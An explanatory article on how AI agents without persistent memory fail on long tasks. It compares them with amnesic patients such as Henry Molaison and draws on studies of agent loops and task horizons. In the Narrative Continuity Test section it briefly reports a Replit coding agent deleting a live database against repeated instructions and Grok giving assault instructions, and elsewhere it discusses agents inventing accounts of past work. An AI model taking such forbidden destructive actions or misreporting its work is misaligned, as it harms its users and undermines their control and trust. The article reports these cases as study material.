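# How AI agents without memory fail on long tasks, and what adding memory changes

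## Memory in people with amnesia and in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and operate other programs, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. Unless a developer adds some form of memory, an agent retains nothing it did or learned in earlier runs. An agent that spent Monday tracing a fault in a payroll program starts a new run on Tuesday with no record of the fault or the search.

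People with anterograde amnesia are in a comparable condition. They cannot form new lasting memories, but they keep most of what they knew before their illness or injury. Someone with a very severe form can talk sensibly about a newspaper article and, a few minutes later, not remember reading it. Neuropsychologists have studied such patients since the 1950s and recorded what they can still do, which aids help them and what mistakes they make. These records suggest where an AI agent without memory is likely to fail on long tasks, although brains and language models differ enough that this inference needs its own justification. They are also relevant when a developer gives an agent lasting memory and its behaviour starts to depend on its past.

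### How an agent runs

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation produces a passage of writing. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and normally stay fixed once the developer releases the model. The weights store what the model learned in training, such as English grammar or the Python programming language. Any other information has to be in the context window, the text the model can process at one time.

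A model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages the loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that crashes on starting. The scaffold puts its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into the context. The model produces a command that starts the program. The scaffold executes the command and adds the error message to the context. The model then works from the whole text, from the first instruction to the error message, and produces another command, perhaps one that opens the faulty file. The growing text is all that links one step to the next. (Computers save intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, but these add no information beyond the text.)

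A session is one continuous run of this kind, and it ends when the scaffold clears the context. The next session starts with the same weights and a context window that contains only the same standing instructions.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory designs for agents, write a single step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \operatorname{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t).$$

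Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ (the error message, say), $\mathcal{I}$ is the standing instruction, $\mathcal{M}$ is a store of records outside the model, and $m_t$ is whatever a search of that store returns for the present observation. The policy $\pi_\theta$ turns these inputs into probabilities over the possible actions, and the action $a_t$ is sampled from them. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because nothing the agent does changes them, so the past can affect the action only through $m_t$. Without any store, the action would depend on the instruction and the present observation alone. A running agent has at least a temporary store, its context, which still holds the earlier steps of the session.

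### Three ways an agent can lack memory

An agent can lose information within a session, keep nothing between sessions, or fail to store new learning in its weights. Developers can fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

An agent loses information within a session because its context window has a fixed size. Every command, every file the agent opens and every error message takes up space, and a long run produces more text than the window can hold. A simple scaffold drops the oldest text first, which may include the user's original request. Other scaffolds use compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the context with a summary. This lets the run continue, but the agent loses any detail the summary omits unless it wrote that detail to a file or can find it out again. For example, an agent might reject a repair because it corrupted a database, but after compaction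 have only a note that several repairs failed.

Compaction can still be better than the alternative. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 model scored higher and was more efficient on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must discover, when it retained its reasoning from earlier steps and used compaction. The reported gain is for both changes together, so compaction's share is unclear.

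The loss between sessions is different because the products of the work often survive. An agent in a new session can read the repaired program on the disk, but it has lost the history of why the code has its present shape, what the user said about it, and which other repairs failed. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. How much of the lost history it preserves depends on its design. A memoryless agent carries none of its own experience from one session to the next, and is the closest parallel to a person with anterograde amnesia.

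Even an agent with a large store of notes is limited by its fixed weights, which are the same on the thousandth task as on the first. The agent may retrieve a note about an old mistake and avoid repeating it, but if the search misses the note, the model is as likely to make the mistake as before. Luo and colleagues build this limit into their definition of agent memory as an external store between the frozen knowledge in the weights and a changing environment. Developers do train new models, and may use records of earlier agents' work to do it, but that training happens outside the agent's run and changes the model for every user.

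A larger context window delays the loss of material within a session but doesn't carry anything into the next one. Stored notes help in later sessions without changing the model's weights. Training on new experience would change the weights, but it would be a poor way to recover the exact wording of a request that the scaffold dropped an hour earlier.

### Kinds of human memory

Psychologists divide human memory by how long it lasts and by what it holds. Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds while a person uses it, as when someone reads a telephone number and dials it. Long-term memory has several kinds. Episodic memory holds particular events a person took part in, including when and where they happened. Semantic memory holds facts and the meanings of words, usually without any recollection of learning them. Psychologists call both of these declarative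 memory because people can state what they remember. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle, which people show by doing them and find hard to put into words.

Brain injury can damage one kind of memory and spare another. A man known as "Gene" injured his frontal and temporal lobes in a motorcycle accident and afterwards could not recall a single episode of his life, not even a train derailment near his house. He still knew that he owned a car and two motorcycles, and he could name his classmates in a school photograph. A woman with temporal lobe damage from encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, had the opposite problem. She lost the meanings of many simple words and much of her knowledge of history, but could describe her wedding and her father's death in detail. Few cases are this clear-cut, and clinicians cannot always tell whether a patient remembers an event or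 only knows that it happened.

People with anterograde amnesia cannot form new lasting memories after their injury, while people with retrograde amnesia lose memories formed before it. Many patients have some of both. Retrograde amnesia often most affects memories from the last years before the injury and leaves childhood memories intact, which suggests that older memories come to depend less on the damaged tissue.

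### Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison (1926–2008), called "H.M." in the scientific literature until his death, is the best-known patient with anterograde amnesia. He had minor epileptic seizures from the age of 10 and major ones from 16. By 27 he could no longer work, despite high doses of medication. In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville, at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of Molaison's brain. The operation took out much of the hippocampus, which doctors did not yet know was essential for forming memories. It partly controlled the seizures but left Molaison with severe amnesia for the remaining 55 years of his life.

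Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957. Molaison forgot people he met and things that happened, often within about half a minute. Researchers told him that he was famous in their field, but he did not remember it. He had also lost most of his memories from the one or two years before the operation and some from as far back as 11 years before it, though he could recall his childhood well.

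Molaison kept many of his mental abilities after the surgery. He scored normally on intelligence tests and could repeat a list of numbers as well as people without amnesia, so his working memory was sound. He did crosswords and could answer clues that drew on what he had known before 1953. His ability to learn new facts was very poor, but he occasionally linked one to something he already knew. For example, he knew about polio before the operation and later connected it with the name of Jonas Salk, who developed a vaccine after the surgery. He also drew a detailed floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the surgery. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, attributed this to his daily walks from room to room and to some surviving brain tissue that handles spatial information.

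The most surprising result came from Milner's mirror-drawing experiment in the early 1960s, in which Molaison learned a new skill but never remembered having practised it. Milner gave him a drawing of one star inside another and asked him to trace a line in the narrow gap between them while he watched only the reflection of his hand and paper in a mirror. Everyone finds this difficult at first, because the reflection reverses some of the movements. Molaison strayed outside the lines about 30 times on his first attempt, about 20 on the second, 12 on the third and only five or six on the tenth. He did better still the next day, and on the third day he made almost no errors. He later learned three other motor tasks that Corkin gave him. Psychologists took these results as strong evidence that procedural memory relies on different parts of the brain from declarative memory.

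After Molaison's death, Jacopo Annese and his team cut his brain into 2,401 slices. In an anatomical study published in 2014, they reported that about half of the hippocampal tissue had survived the operation. They also found a small area of damage in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and control. Scoville may have caused this damage when he lifted the frontal lobe to reach the tissue beneath. These results complicated the account, presented in textbooks for decades, of Molaison as a pure case of hippocampal loss. The behavioural findings stand, but it is harder to say which injury produced which deficit.

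Much of the other clinical evidence comes from people with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a severe lack of vitamin B1 (thiamine), most often in people with long-standing alcohol use disorder. It damages memory for events far more than other mental abilities and leaves many skills intact. Some patients also confabulate, meaning they give false accounts of the past without intending to deceive.

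### Human memory and its counterparts in an agent

Each human kind of memory has a rough counterpart in an agent, and some of the matches are poor.

| In a person | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Text in the context window | The window can hold whole documents word for word; a person holds a few items |
| Episodic memory | Records of earlier sessions that the agent retrieves into its context | A memoryless agent has no such records; an agent with a store reads its own past as it would read anyone's notes |
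| Semantic memory | General knowledge in the weights, plus any facts in stored notes | The knowledge in the weights stops where training stopped |
| Procedural memory | Skills in the weights | No good counterpart for a skill that grows with practice after release |
| Consolidation, the slow process that makes new memories last | None | Nothing passes from the context into the weights during a run |

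Within one session, an agent's context window can hold the full text of a long conversation, while Molaison might lose track of one in under a minute. The comparison with dense amnesia therefore fits best between sessions or after compaction, and badly in the middle of a short task.

Unlike Molaison, an AI agent without memory doesn't improve with practice. He cut his errors from about 30 to five or six over ten attempts, though he couldn't remember any earlier attempt. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an agent six independent runs at each task. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR keeps the runs independent to get a clean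 estimate of the success rate, but an agent with fixed weights and no memory store would do no better if the runs followed one another, because it would start the sixth with nothing learned from the first five.

### Long-horizon tasks

A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and is often too long for one session. The dependence matters more than the amount of work. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical example of a task that takes many hours is debugging a complex system, which requires memory because each repair exposes new problems "that only make sense if you know what you already tried."

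METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and the speed of the agent does not enter. For each agent it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to this human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Progress has since quickened, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment,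 Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The people whose work sets METR's human times have professional skill but no history with the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes two hours for someone with no memory of the project. An employee who has spent a year on the same program might finish far sooner, largely because of what they remember, and METR's times don't reflect this advantage.

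Success rates in actual work are lower than test results might suggest, but they are also rising fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may have come from staff choosing better which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months.

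Length is only one thing that makes a task hard for an agent. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Judgement is another weak point. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent that fails after six hours may have lost track of what it had already tried, or it may have had a bad idea in the first ten minutes. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change what the agent can remember while keeping the model and task the same.

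## Whether amnesic patients can predict how agents fail

Anyone who understands how an agent runs can work out that it will forget things if it has no memory. The clinical record of amnesia is useful only if it also shows which mistakes follow from forgetting. The case for relying on it has three premises:

1. Dense (very severe) amnesia removes the ability to form new lasting memories and leaves much of a person's intellect intact.
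2. A memoryless agent has the same profile. It reasons well and retains none of its own experience.
3. The mistakes that amnesic patients make come from this profile, and not from other damage to their brains.

If all three premises are true, memoryless agents should make the same kinds of mistakes as the patients. This doesn't require language models to work like brains. An office that replaced its entire staff every day would have some of Molaison's problems too. But each premise has to be true. For example, if the patients' mistakes came mostly from damage to some ability other than memory, any resemblance to an agent's mistakes would be a coincidence.

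### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have likened language models to people with amnesia, usually to explain a weakness or argue for a new design. *TransformerFAM* (2024), which proposed a network with a form of working memory, compared models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who forgets events after about ten minutes and tattoos important facts on his body. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues used amnesia to motivate a network whose parts update at different speeds.

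In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy contrasted a language model with a new coworker, who gradually learns how the organisation works and builds up expertise, partly through sleep. A model doesn't do this by itself, so developers have to control what goes into its context window. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces a post in which Karpathy compared models to the man in *Memento*, "except we haven't given them their scratchpad yet." He wanted models to write down general lessons about solving problems, and he regarded ChatGPT's memory feature as a crude first step.

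In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) used the comparison to forecast whether agents will be given memory. He asked how employable a knowledgeable person with dense anterograde amnesia would be. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. But even data entry goes better when the worker learns which errors keep coming up, and a large project requires remembering which parts are finished. Herd concluded that companies would have a strong economic reason to give agents memory, which he thought could also change the agents' values. He raised the possibility that METR's tasks need little memory. If so, the rapid growth in time horizons would not show that agents can do without it.

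In the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen noted that no one with anterograde amnesia was known to have produced a major new idea, and suggested that models with frozen weights might be unable to for the same reason. Another possible reason he gave was that models, unlike human researchers, don't keep thinking between tasks. The inference from amnesia is weak because dense amnesia is rare and very few people make major discoveries, so we would expect to find no amnesic discoverer even if amnesia didn't prevent discovery. The mistakes clinicians have seen patients make are a better basis for prediction than the absence of major discoveries in such a small group.

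### The Narrative Continuity Test

The most detailed comparison comes from Stefano Natangelo, a physician at the University of Milan. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, proposed judging an AI system by whether it remains the same conversation partner over time and across gaps between conversations. A system would have to meet five conditions together:

- Situated memory: it keeps important facts, places them in time and brings them up when they matter.
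- Goal persistence: it holds to its objectives until they are complete or someone revises them.
- Autonomous self-correction: it detects its own errors without prompting, and its corrections last.
- Stylistic and semantic stability: its manner and its positions on facts change only for a stated reason.
- Persona and role continuity: it stays within its declared role.

If a user mentions a food allergy in one conversation and asks for help with meals four conversations later, a system with situated memory would take the allergy into account without a reminder. Natangelo argues that current systems tend to fail to do this even when they have stored the allergy, because nothing marks it as more important than a passing remark.

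Natangelo draws on Korsakoff syndrome to explain how agents without memory fail. Patients with the syndrome talk fluently but don't retain new experiences. They may confabulate, and they confuse the order of events. Natangelo finds a similar pattern in the output of language models, though he says explicitly that the similarity is in function, not experience. He also argues that losing memory sets off a cascade in which models abandon goals, stop following corrections, and drift from their positions and roles. He thinks larger context windows would not help because they hold trivial and vital information alike. He does not consider searching stored notes a sign of memory either, and compares it to rereading a diary every few seconds.

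The test is a conceptual framework, with no procedure, pass mark or experimental results. Natangelo illustrates it with real incidents, but some of them are hard to attribute to a lack of memory. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database although its user had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make such changes. If those warnings were still in the context window, forgetting cannot explain what the agent did. In another case, the chatbot Grok gave instructions for an assault. Natangelo describes this failure as immediate, so the system had no time to forget anything.

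### What amnesia spares

The first premise has good support. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, summarises results from three groups of Korsakoff patients whom he and his colleagues had tested. The figures below are group averages. The general population averages 100 on both IQ and the memory index.

| Number of patients | Estimated IQ before illness | IQ when tested | Memory index |
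|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 106.3 | 101.8 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 104.3 | 105.3 | 54.7 |
| 13 | 107.8 | 97.4 | 66.6 |

Individual cases can be more striking. One woman had an estimated IQ of 115 before her illness and the same score after it, but her memory index was below 50. These numbers partly reflect Kopelman's definition of the syndrome, which covers only patients whose memory is far worse than their other abilities. Other clinicians include people with more widespread impairment. But the argument depends only on whether some patients have this profile, and they do.

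All the patients in the first two groups lived in institutions or relied heavily on carers, even though their IQs were normal. Intelligence tests, like many tests of AI models, consist of short problems that each include everything needed to solve them. A high score on either is poor evidence that a person or an agent can manage work that lasts for weeks.

K.C., a man who could not remember a single event of his life, still understood that the past cannot change and that his actions affect the future. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) tested him because scientists and novelists have often described people with amnesia as "stuck in time", which suggests that they live for the moment and ignore consequences. When asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said he didn't know and described his state of mind as "blank". But he put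 10 of 15 events from his own life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about.

K.C. was also willing to wait for a larger reward. The researchers offered him hypothetical choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, with delays of up to ten years. His choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of 18 people without amnesia, whereas someone trapped in the present should take the early money far more often. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest one percent for living for present pleasure. Three patients with less severe amnesia gave similar results. Kwan's *Individuals With Amnesia are not Stuck in Time* extended this work to patients whose amnesia had different causes.

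Amnesia can still disturb a person's experience of time. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes people with severe amnesia who were alert and spoke fluently but repeatedly felt that they had just woken up. This finding is about how amnesia feels and gives no reason to expect them to plan poorly.

These results give no reason to expect that an agent without memory will be impulsive or indifferent to the future. It should plan sensibly from whatever is in its context but lose the particular plan it made yesterday. K.C.'s case also fits poorly with Natangelo's cascade, because his attitudes stayed coherent without any memory of events to support them. After his accident he changed from a daredevil to a calm, quiet man, and he could describe his new personality accurately.

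This kind of amnesia does impair some abilities other than memory. Craver and colleagues note that patients have great difficulty imagining scenes and retelling stories they know. Keven, Kurczek and colleagues (2017) argue in *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* that such patients can still put a story together, which would mean that their difficulty is in supplying the details. A language model, by contrast, can produce as much detail as anyone asks for, so it might well write something plausible where K.C. could not come up with anything.

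### Where an agent differs from a patient

The second premise is true only between sessions and after compaction. Before that, the agent still has the record of its work in its context window, which can hold hundreds of pages, as *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* points out. The agent may overlook something in a very long text, but it hasn't lost that information. Mistakes caused by missing memory should therefore cluster just after a new session starts or a compaction occurs. If an agent repeats a failed command while the error message is still in its context, amnesia doesn't explain the mistake.

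Between sessions, an agent retains less than a patient with amnesia does. According to the 2015 review *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, people with amnesia perform normally or nearly so on many tests of implicit learning, which affects behaviour without conscious recollection. They can acquire skills, as Molaison did in the mirror-drawing experiment. They also show priming, such as recognising a word faster after recently reading it, even if they don't remember reading it. An agent with fixed weights keeps no equivalent of these skills or priming effects once its context is gone.

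Behrouz and colleagues trace this to how most language models are built. Attention, the part of the network that draws on the context, adapts with every new token. The feedforward layers, which the researchers treat as the model's long-term memory, never change after training. The researchers describe these update rates as infinity and zero, with nothing in between, whereas the brain stabilises new memories over minutes and reorganises them during sleep.

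Implicit learning doesn't protect patients from every repeated mistake. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks and have to learn which pay best in the long run. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues cite findings that people with hippocampal damage never develop a clear preference for the good decks, even after many draws. Patients seem to get better at tracing a star through practice alone, but choosing well among uncertain options may depend on remembering how earlier choices turned out. Much of an agent's work, such as deciding which repair to try next, is closer to the card game.

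An agent's main advantage over an amnesic patient is that it can use notes more easily. A patient has to remember that the notebook exists, look for it and read it at human speed. A scaffold can put an agent's notes into its context at the start of every session, and the model can process pages of them in seconds. Developers can also train a model on tasks that it can complete only by writing good notes and consulting them later. The model then keeps that habit in its weights, whereas a patient has to learn it with a damaged memory. Natangelo may be right that rereading a diary isn't memory, but that doesn't affect the agent's work as long as it reads the right note in time. His allergy example shows how the right note might not be read in time. Patients therefore show reasonably well how notes fail, but they are a poor guide to how much an agent can achieve with them.

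The second premise may also stop being true. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes disagreement over how soon models will be able to keep learning after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did not expect a solution within the next few years, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. An agent whose weights changed as it worked would no longer resemble someone with dense amnesia, even without notes.

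### Damage outside the memory system

The third premise is the weakest, because illness and injury rarely damage only one part of the brain. According to Herd, two patients, K.C. and Molaison, accounted for most of the clinical literature on dense amnesia when he studied it. K.C. had damage in several regions beyond the hippocampus and its surroundings, and Molaison had some in the prefrontal cortex. The three patients of Servais and colleagues had damage relatively limited to the hippocampus, but in one the inflammation reached part of the frontal lobe, another had received radiotherapy to the whole brain, and the third had had a stroke.

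The problem is most serious in Korsakoff syndrome, which often affects the frontal lobes as well as the memory system. Frontal damage can make people perseverate, meaning they continue a response after it has stopped being appropriate. One of Kopelman's patients, a 61-year-old man, did very badly on a test in which he had to sort cards by a rule that changed from time to time, and many of his errors came from sticking to the old rule. People who perseverate may repeat a step even when they can see their first attempt, whereas people with amnesia repeat it because they have forgotten the first attempt, so an observer might mistake one for the other. Experiments on agents can separate the two by keeping the record of the first attempt in the context or removing it.

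The link between confabulation and memory loss is even weaker. Kopelman attributed the same man's persistent confabulation to shrinkage of the frontal lobes, in line with earlier studies. In several other patients, confabulation faded while the amnesia remained. The secretary confabulated profusely when she entered hospital and stopped within about a month, but her memory was still extremely poor when Kopelman tested it later. The 2015 review also notes that none of the 79 confabulating patients surveyed in earlier research had damage to the hippocampus. Amnesia alone often leaves the mind blank, as it did when K.C. tried to think about the next day.

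If memoryless agents invent accounts of their past, as the comparison with amnesic patients predicts, their lack of memory may have little to do with it. Language models learn to produce likely text, and an account of work that never happened can be very likely text. Karpathy lists hallucination, the production of false statements, as a separate weakness from amnesia and links it to models' poor knowledge of themselves. An agent could therefore confirm the prediction for reasons that would apply equally to an agent with an excellent memory.

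The predictions that agents will repeat steps, forget intentions and depend on external aids have a firmer basis, because each problem follows directly from the loss of a record, regardless of the patient's other impairments. Agents should leave errors uncorrected more often than amnesic patients do, because agents lack the implicit learning that patients keep.

### Five predictions

The predictions apply to an agent that has lost the record of its earlier work. A fair test runs the same model on the same task with and without that record.

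1. Repeated steps: the agent will redo finished work and retry failed attempts. Evidence against: it repeats itself just as often with the record in its context.
2. Forgotten intentions: the agent will omit actions it had planned for later. Evidence against: it carries them out equally often without the record or any reminder.
3. Made-up pasts: the agent will give false accounts of earlier sessions. Evidence against: it usually says it has no record, or invents just as much when it has one.
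4. Uncorrected errors: the agent will keep making mistakes it has already made and paid for. Evidence against: a record of those mistakes does nothing to reduce them.
5. Dependence on external aids: the agent's success on long tasks will rely on notes, files and reminders. Evidence against: it does about as well when the experimenter takes them away.

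## Repeated steps and forgotten intentions

The first two predictions are that an agent will lose its place in a task, repeating steps and forgetting what it intended to do. People with dense amnesia make both mistakes, and so do agents. But agents also make them when the information they need is still in the context window, so not every case is due to lost memory.

### Second lunches

In *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal* (1998), Rozin and colleagues offered extra meals to two patients who remembered almost nothing for longer than a minute. On three occasions with each patient, they offered a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the patient finished the first, and both patients readily ate it. After another 10 to 30 minutes they offered a third, which the patients usually began to eat. The researchers concluded that people start and stop eating partly because of what they remember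 about their last meal.

Henry Molaison similarly accepted a second main meal almost immediately after the first and ate everything but the salad, according to *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* (Stevenson and Boutelle, 2024). On six other days, researchers asked him to rate his state before and after meals on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full. His ratings stayed near 50 whether or not he had just eaten, while all eight people in a comparison group felt fuller after a meal. His rating changed after eating only once, when it rose to 75 after the second main meal.

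Molaison's ratings are weaker evidence than they look. In *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985) compared him with five other people with amnesia. They attributed his poor sense of hunger to the loss of his amygdala, which Scoville had removed along with the neighboring hippocampus, rather than to his memory loss. Someone who never feels full might accept a second dinner even with a good memory.

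A meal can still affect people who don't remember eating it. People normally enjoy a food less as they eat it, while other foods keep their appeal. *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals* (2008) found the same effect in patients who couldn't remember having eaten. They liked the food they had just eaten less, but they still ate another meal.

An agent's nearest equivalent of such a trace is a change it has made to its surroundings. If it has already created a folder, a second attempt will probably produce an error message. But if it has emailed an order to a supplier, there may be nothing in its project files to stop it from sending the same order again.

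### Loops

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly the test needed to check the first prediction. Their main agent used Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and worked on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require long sequences of tool calls. At 300 points where the agent was about to act, the researchers made two versions of its context, one with its latest tool call and the result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the context included the call and its result, and in 48.8% when it didn't.

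This is strong evidence that a missing record causes repetition. Even a sensible agent would repeat the call, because without the record it is in the same situation as when it first chose that call. Similarly, the patients who ate a second lunch weren't reasoning badly, since they believed they hadn't eaten.

Over a whole run, the record helps less. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a repeated call with the same arguments and the same result. In one example, an agent counting clusters of servers searched for an unvisited server three times, but got the same one each time because it never marked that server as visited. Loops occurred in 29.0% of runs when the agent kept its full history, 57.3% when it summarised its history at 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when it did so at 2,048. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call even though the exact text of the earlier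 call was still in its context. Amnesia can't explain those repeats, which look more like the perseveration of patients with frontal damage.

The researchers added a program that refused any repeated call and returned the earlier result, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the program.

More capable models also loop more often when they lose part of their history. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest loop rate of three Gemini models with a full history, but its rate was 2.9 times as high in runs where the history was compressed. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because it compares all full-history runs with only those runs long enough to trigger compression, and longer runs offer more chances to loop.

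Across six models, runs with loops failed 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for runs without them. But hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so a better test is to remove the loops and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues trained the model to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the one that had kept it there. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the number of steps per task from 15 to fewer than five, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B improved more, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Most of the smaller model's loops therefore wasted steps on tasks it would have failed anyway.

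### How often repetition and lost history appear among failures

Researchers who sort failed runs by cause regularly find both repetition and memory problems, but the counts are hard to compare. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro and found memory problems in 27 and repeated invalid actions in 13, with some runs showing several problems. Neither count measures amnesia in the sense used here. In the runs with memory problems, the agent had gathered the evidence but failed to find or prioritise it in a long history, and the repeated actions continued despite explicit feedback that they were invalid. The most common problem, found in 38 runs, was settling on a strategy without exploring enough alternatives.

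*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) gives clearer cases of lost information. One agent lost earlier notices about who owned which files because its scaffold had cut the oldest messages. Another, playing Minecraft, lost its earlier navigation decisions when a summary replaced them.

In the largest of these studies, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), failures most often began with errors of reasoning and planning, which suggests that memory is not usually the initial cause. Agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. The researchers used a language model to sort 6,967 mistakes from 2,518 runs into 78 types. A second model agreed with it only weakly on the exact type (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a count of any single type, such as repeated actions, is unreliable.

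An older benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), had agents run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model failed in some runs. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that memory limits were responsible.

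### Small losses over 200 steps

Even a very reliable record will fail somewhere in a long task. Suppose an agent completes 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of losing its record, and redoes every step whose record is missing. It will repeat 200 × 0.01 = 2 steps on average. The chance that it repeats at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

To bring that chance below 5%, the loss rate would have to fall to about 0.026% per step, or one record in 3,900.

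The calculation assumes that every loss leads to a repeat and that losses are independent, but neither assumption is quite realistic. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, when the agent lost the record of a call, it immediately repeated the call about half the time. Compaction replaces many steps at once, so it can remove many records together. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

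| Assumption | Average number of repeats | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Each record has a 1% chance of loss, and every loss causes a repeat | 2 | 87% |
| The same, but only 48.8% of losses cause a repeat | About 1 | 62% |
| Each block of 20 records has a 1% chance of loss, and every loss causes a repeat | 2 | 10% |

The first and third cases have the same average repeat rate, but they would look very different to a user. In the first, most runs repeat a step or two. In the third, nine runs out of ten repeat nothing, and the rest redo at least 20 steps.

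The damage from repeating a step also depends on what the step does. An agent that reads the same file twice wastes a few seconds, but one that pays the same invoice twice loses money. Programmers often design operations so that a second attempt has no further effect, for example by giving each payment a number and rejecting any number the system has already processed. This makes a lost record much less dangerous without improving the agent's memory.

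### Remembering that something is due

Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right time or event, such as taking medicine at nine o'clock or passing on a message when a colleague arrives. *Sleep Improves Prospective Remembering by Facilitating Spontaneous-Associative Retrieval Processes* divides it into a retrospective part, which is knowing what to do, and a prospective part, which is remembering without a prompt that something has to be done. A person who stands in the kitchen wondering why they came in remembers that they meant to do something but has forgotten what it was.

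Lloyd, Oudman and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic future thinking together with observational learning benefits prospective memory*, tested patients with Korsakoff syndrome. In their first experiment, nine patients sorted pictures of household objects into the rooms where they belonged. The researchers then told them to press the space bar instead when a particular object, such as an apple, appeared. After a distracting task of up to five minutes, the patients sorted 45 more pictures, seven of which called for the space bar. Each patient did this in two sessions at least a week apart.

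Across all those sessions, the patients pressed the space bar correctly only once. They still sorted 88.7% of the pictures correctly, so they understood and remembered the main task. At the end they could recall the extra instruction only 16.6% of the time, even when the researchers asked whether they remembered anything about an apple. Most of the patients had forgotten what they were supposed to do, so a reminder that something was due would not have been enough.

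Memory loss may not be the only cause, because frontal damage is also common in Korsakoff syndrome. In a second experiment, a video of someone carrying out the instruction helped patients perform and recall it. This suggests that many of them had never properly learned the written version.

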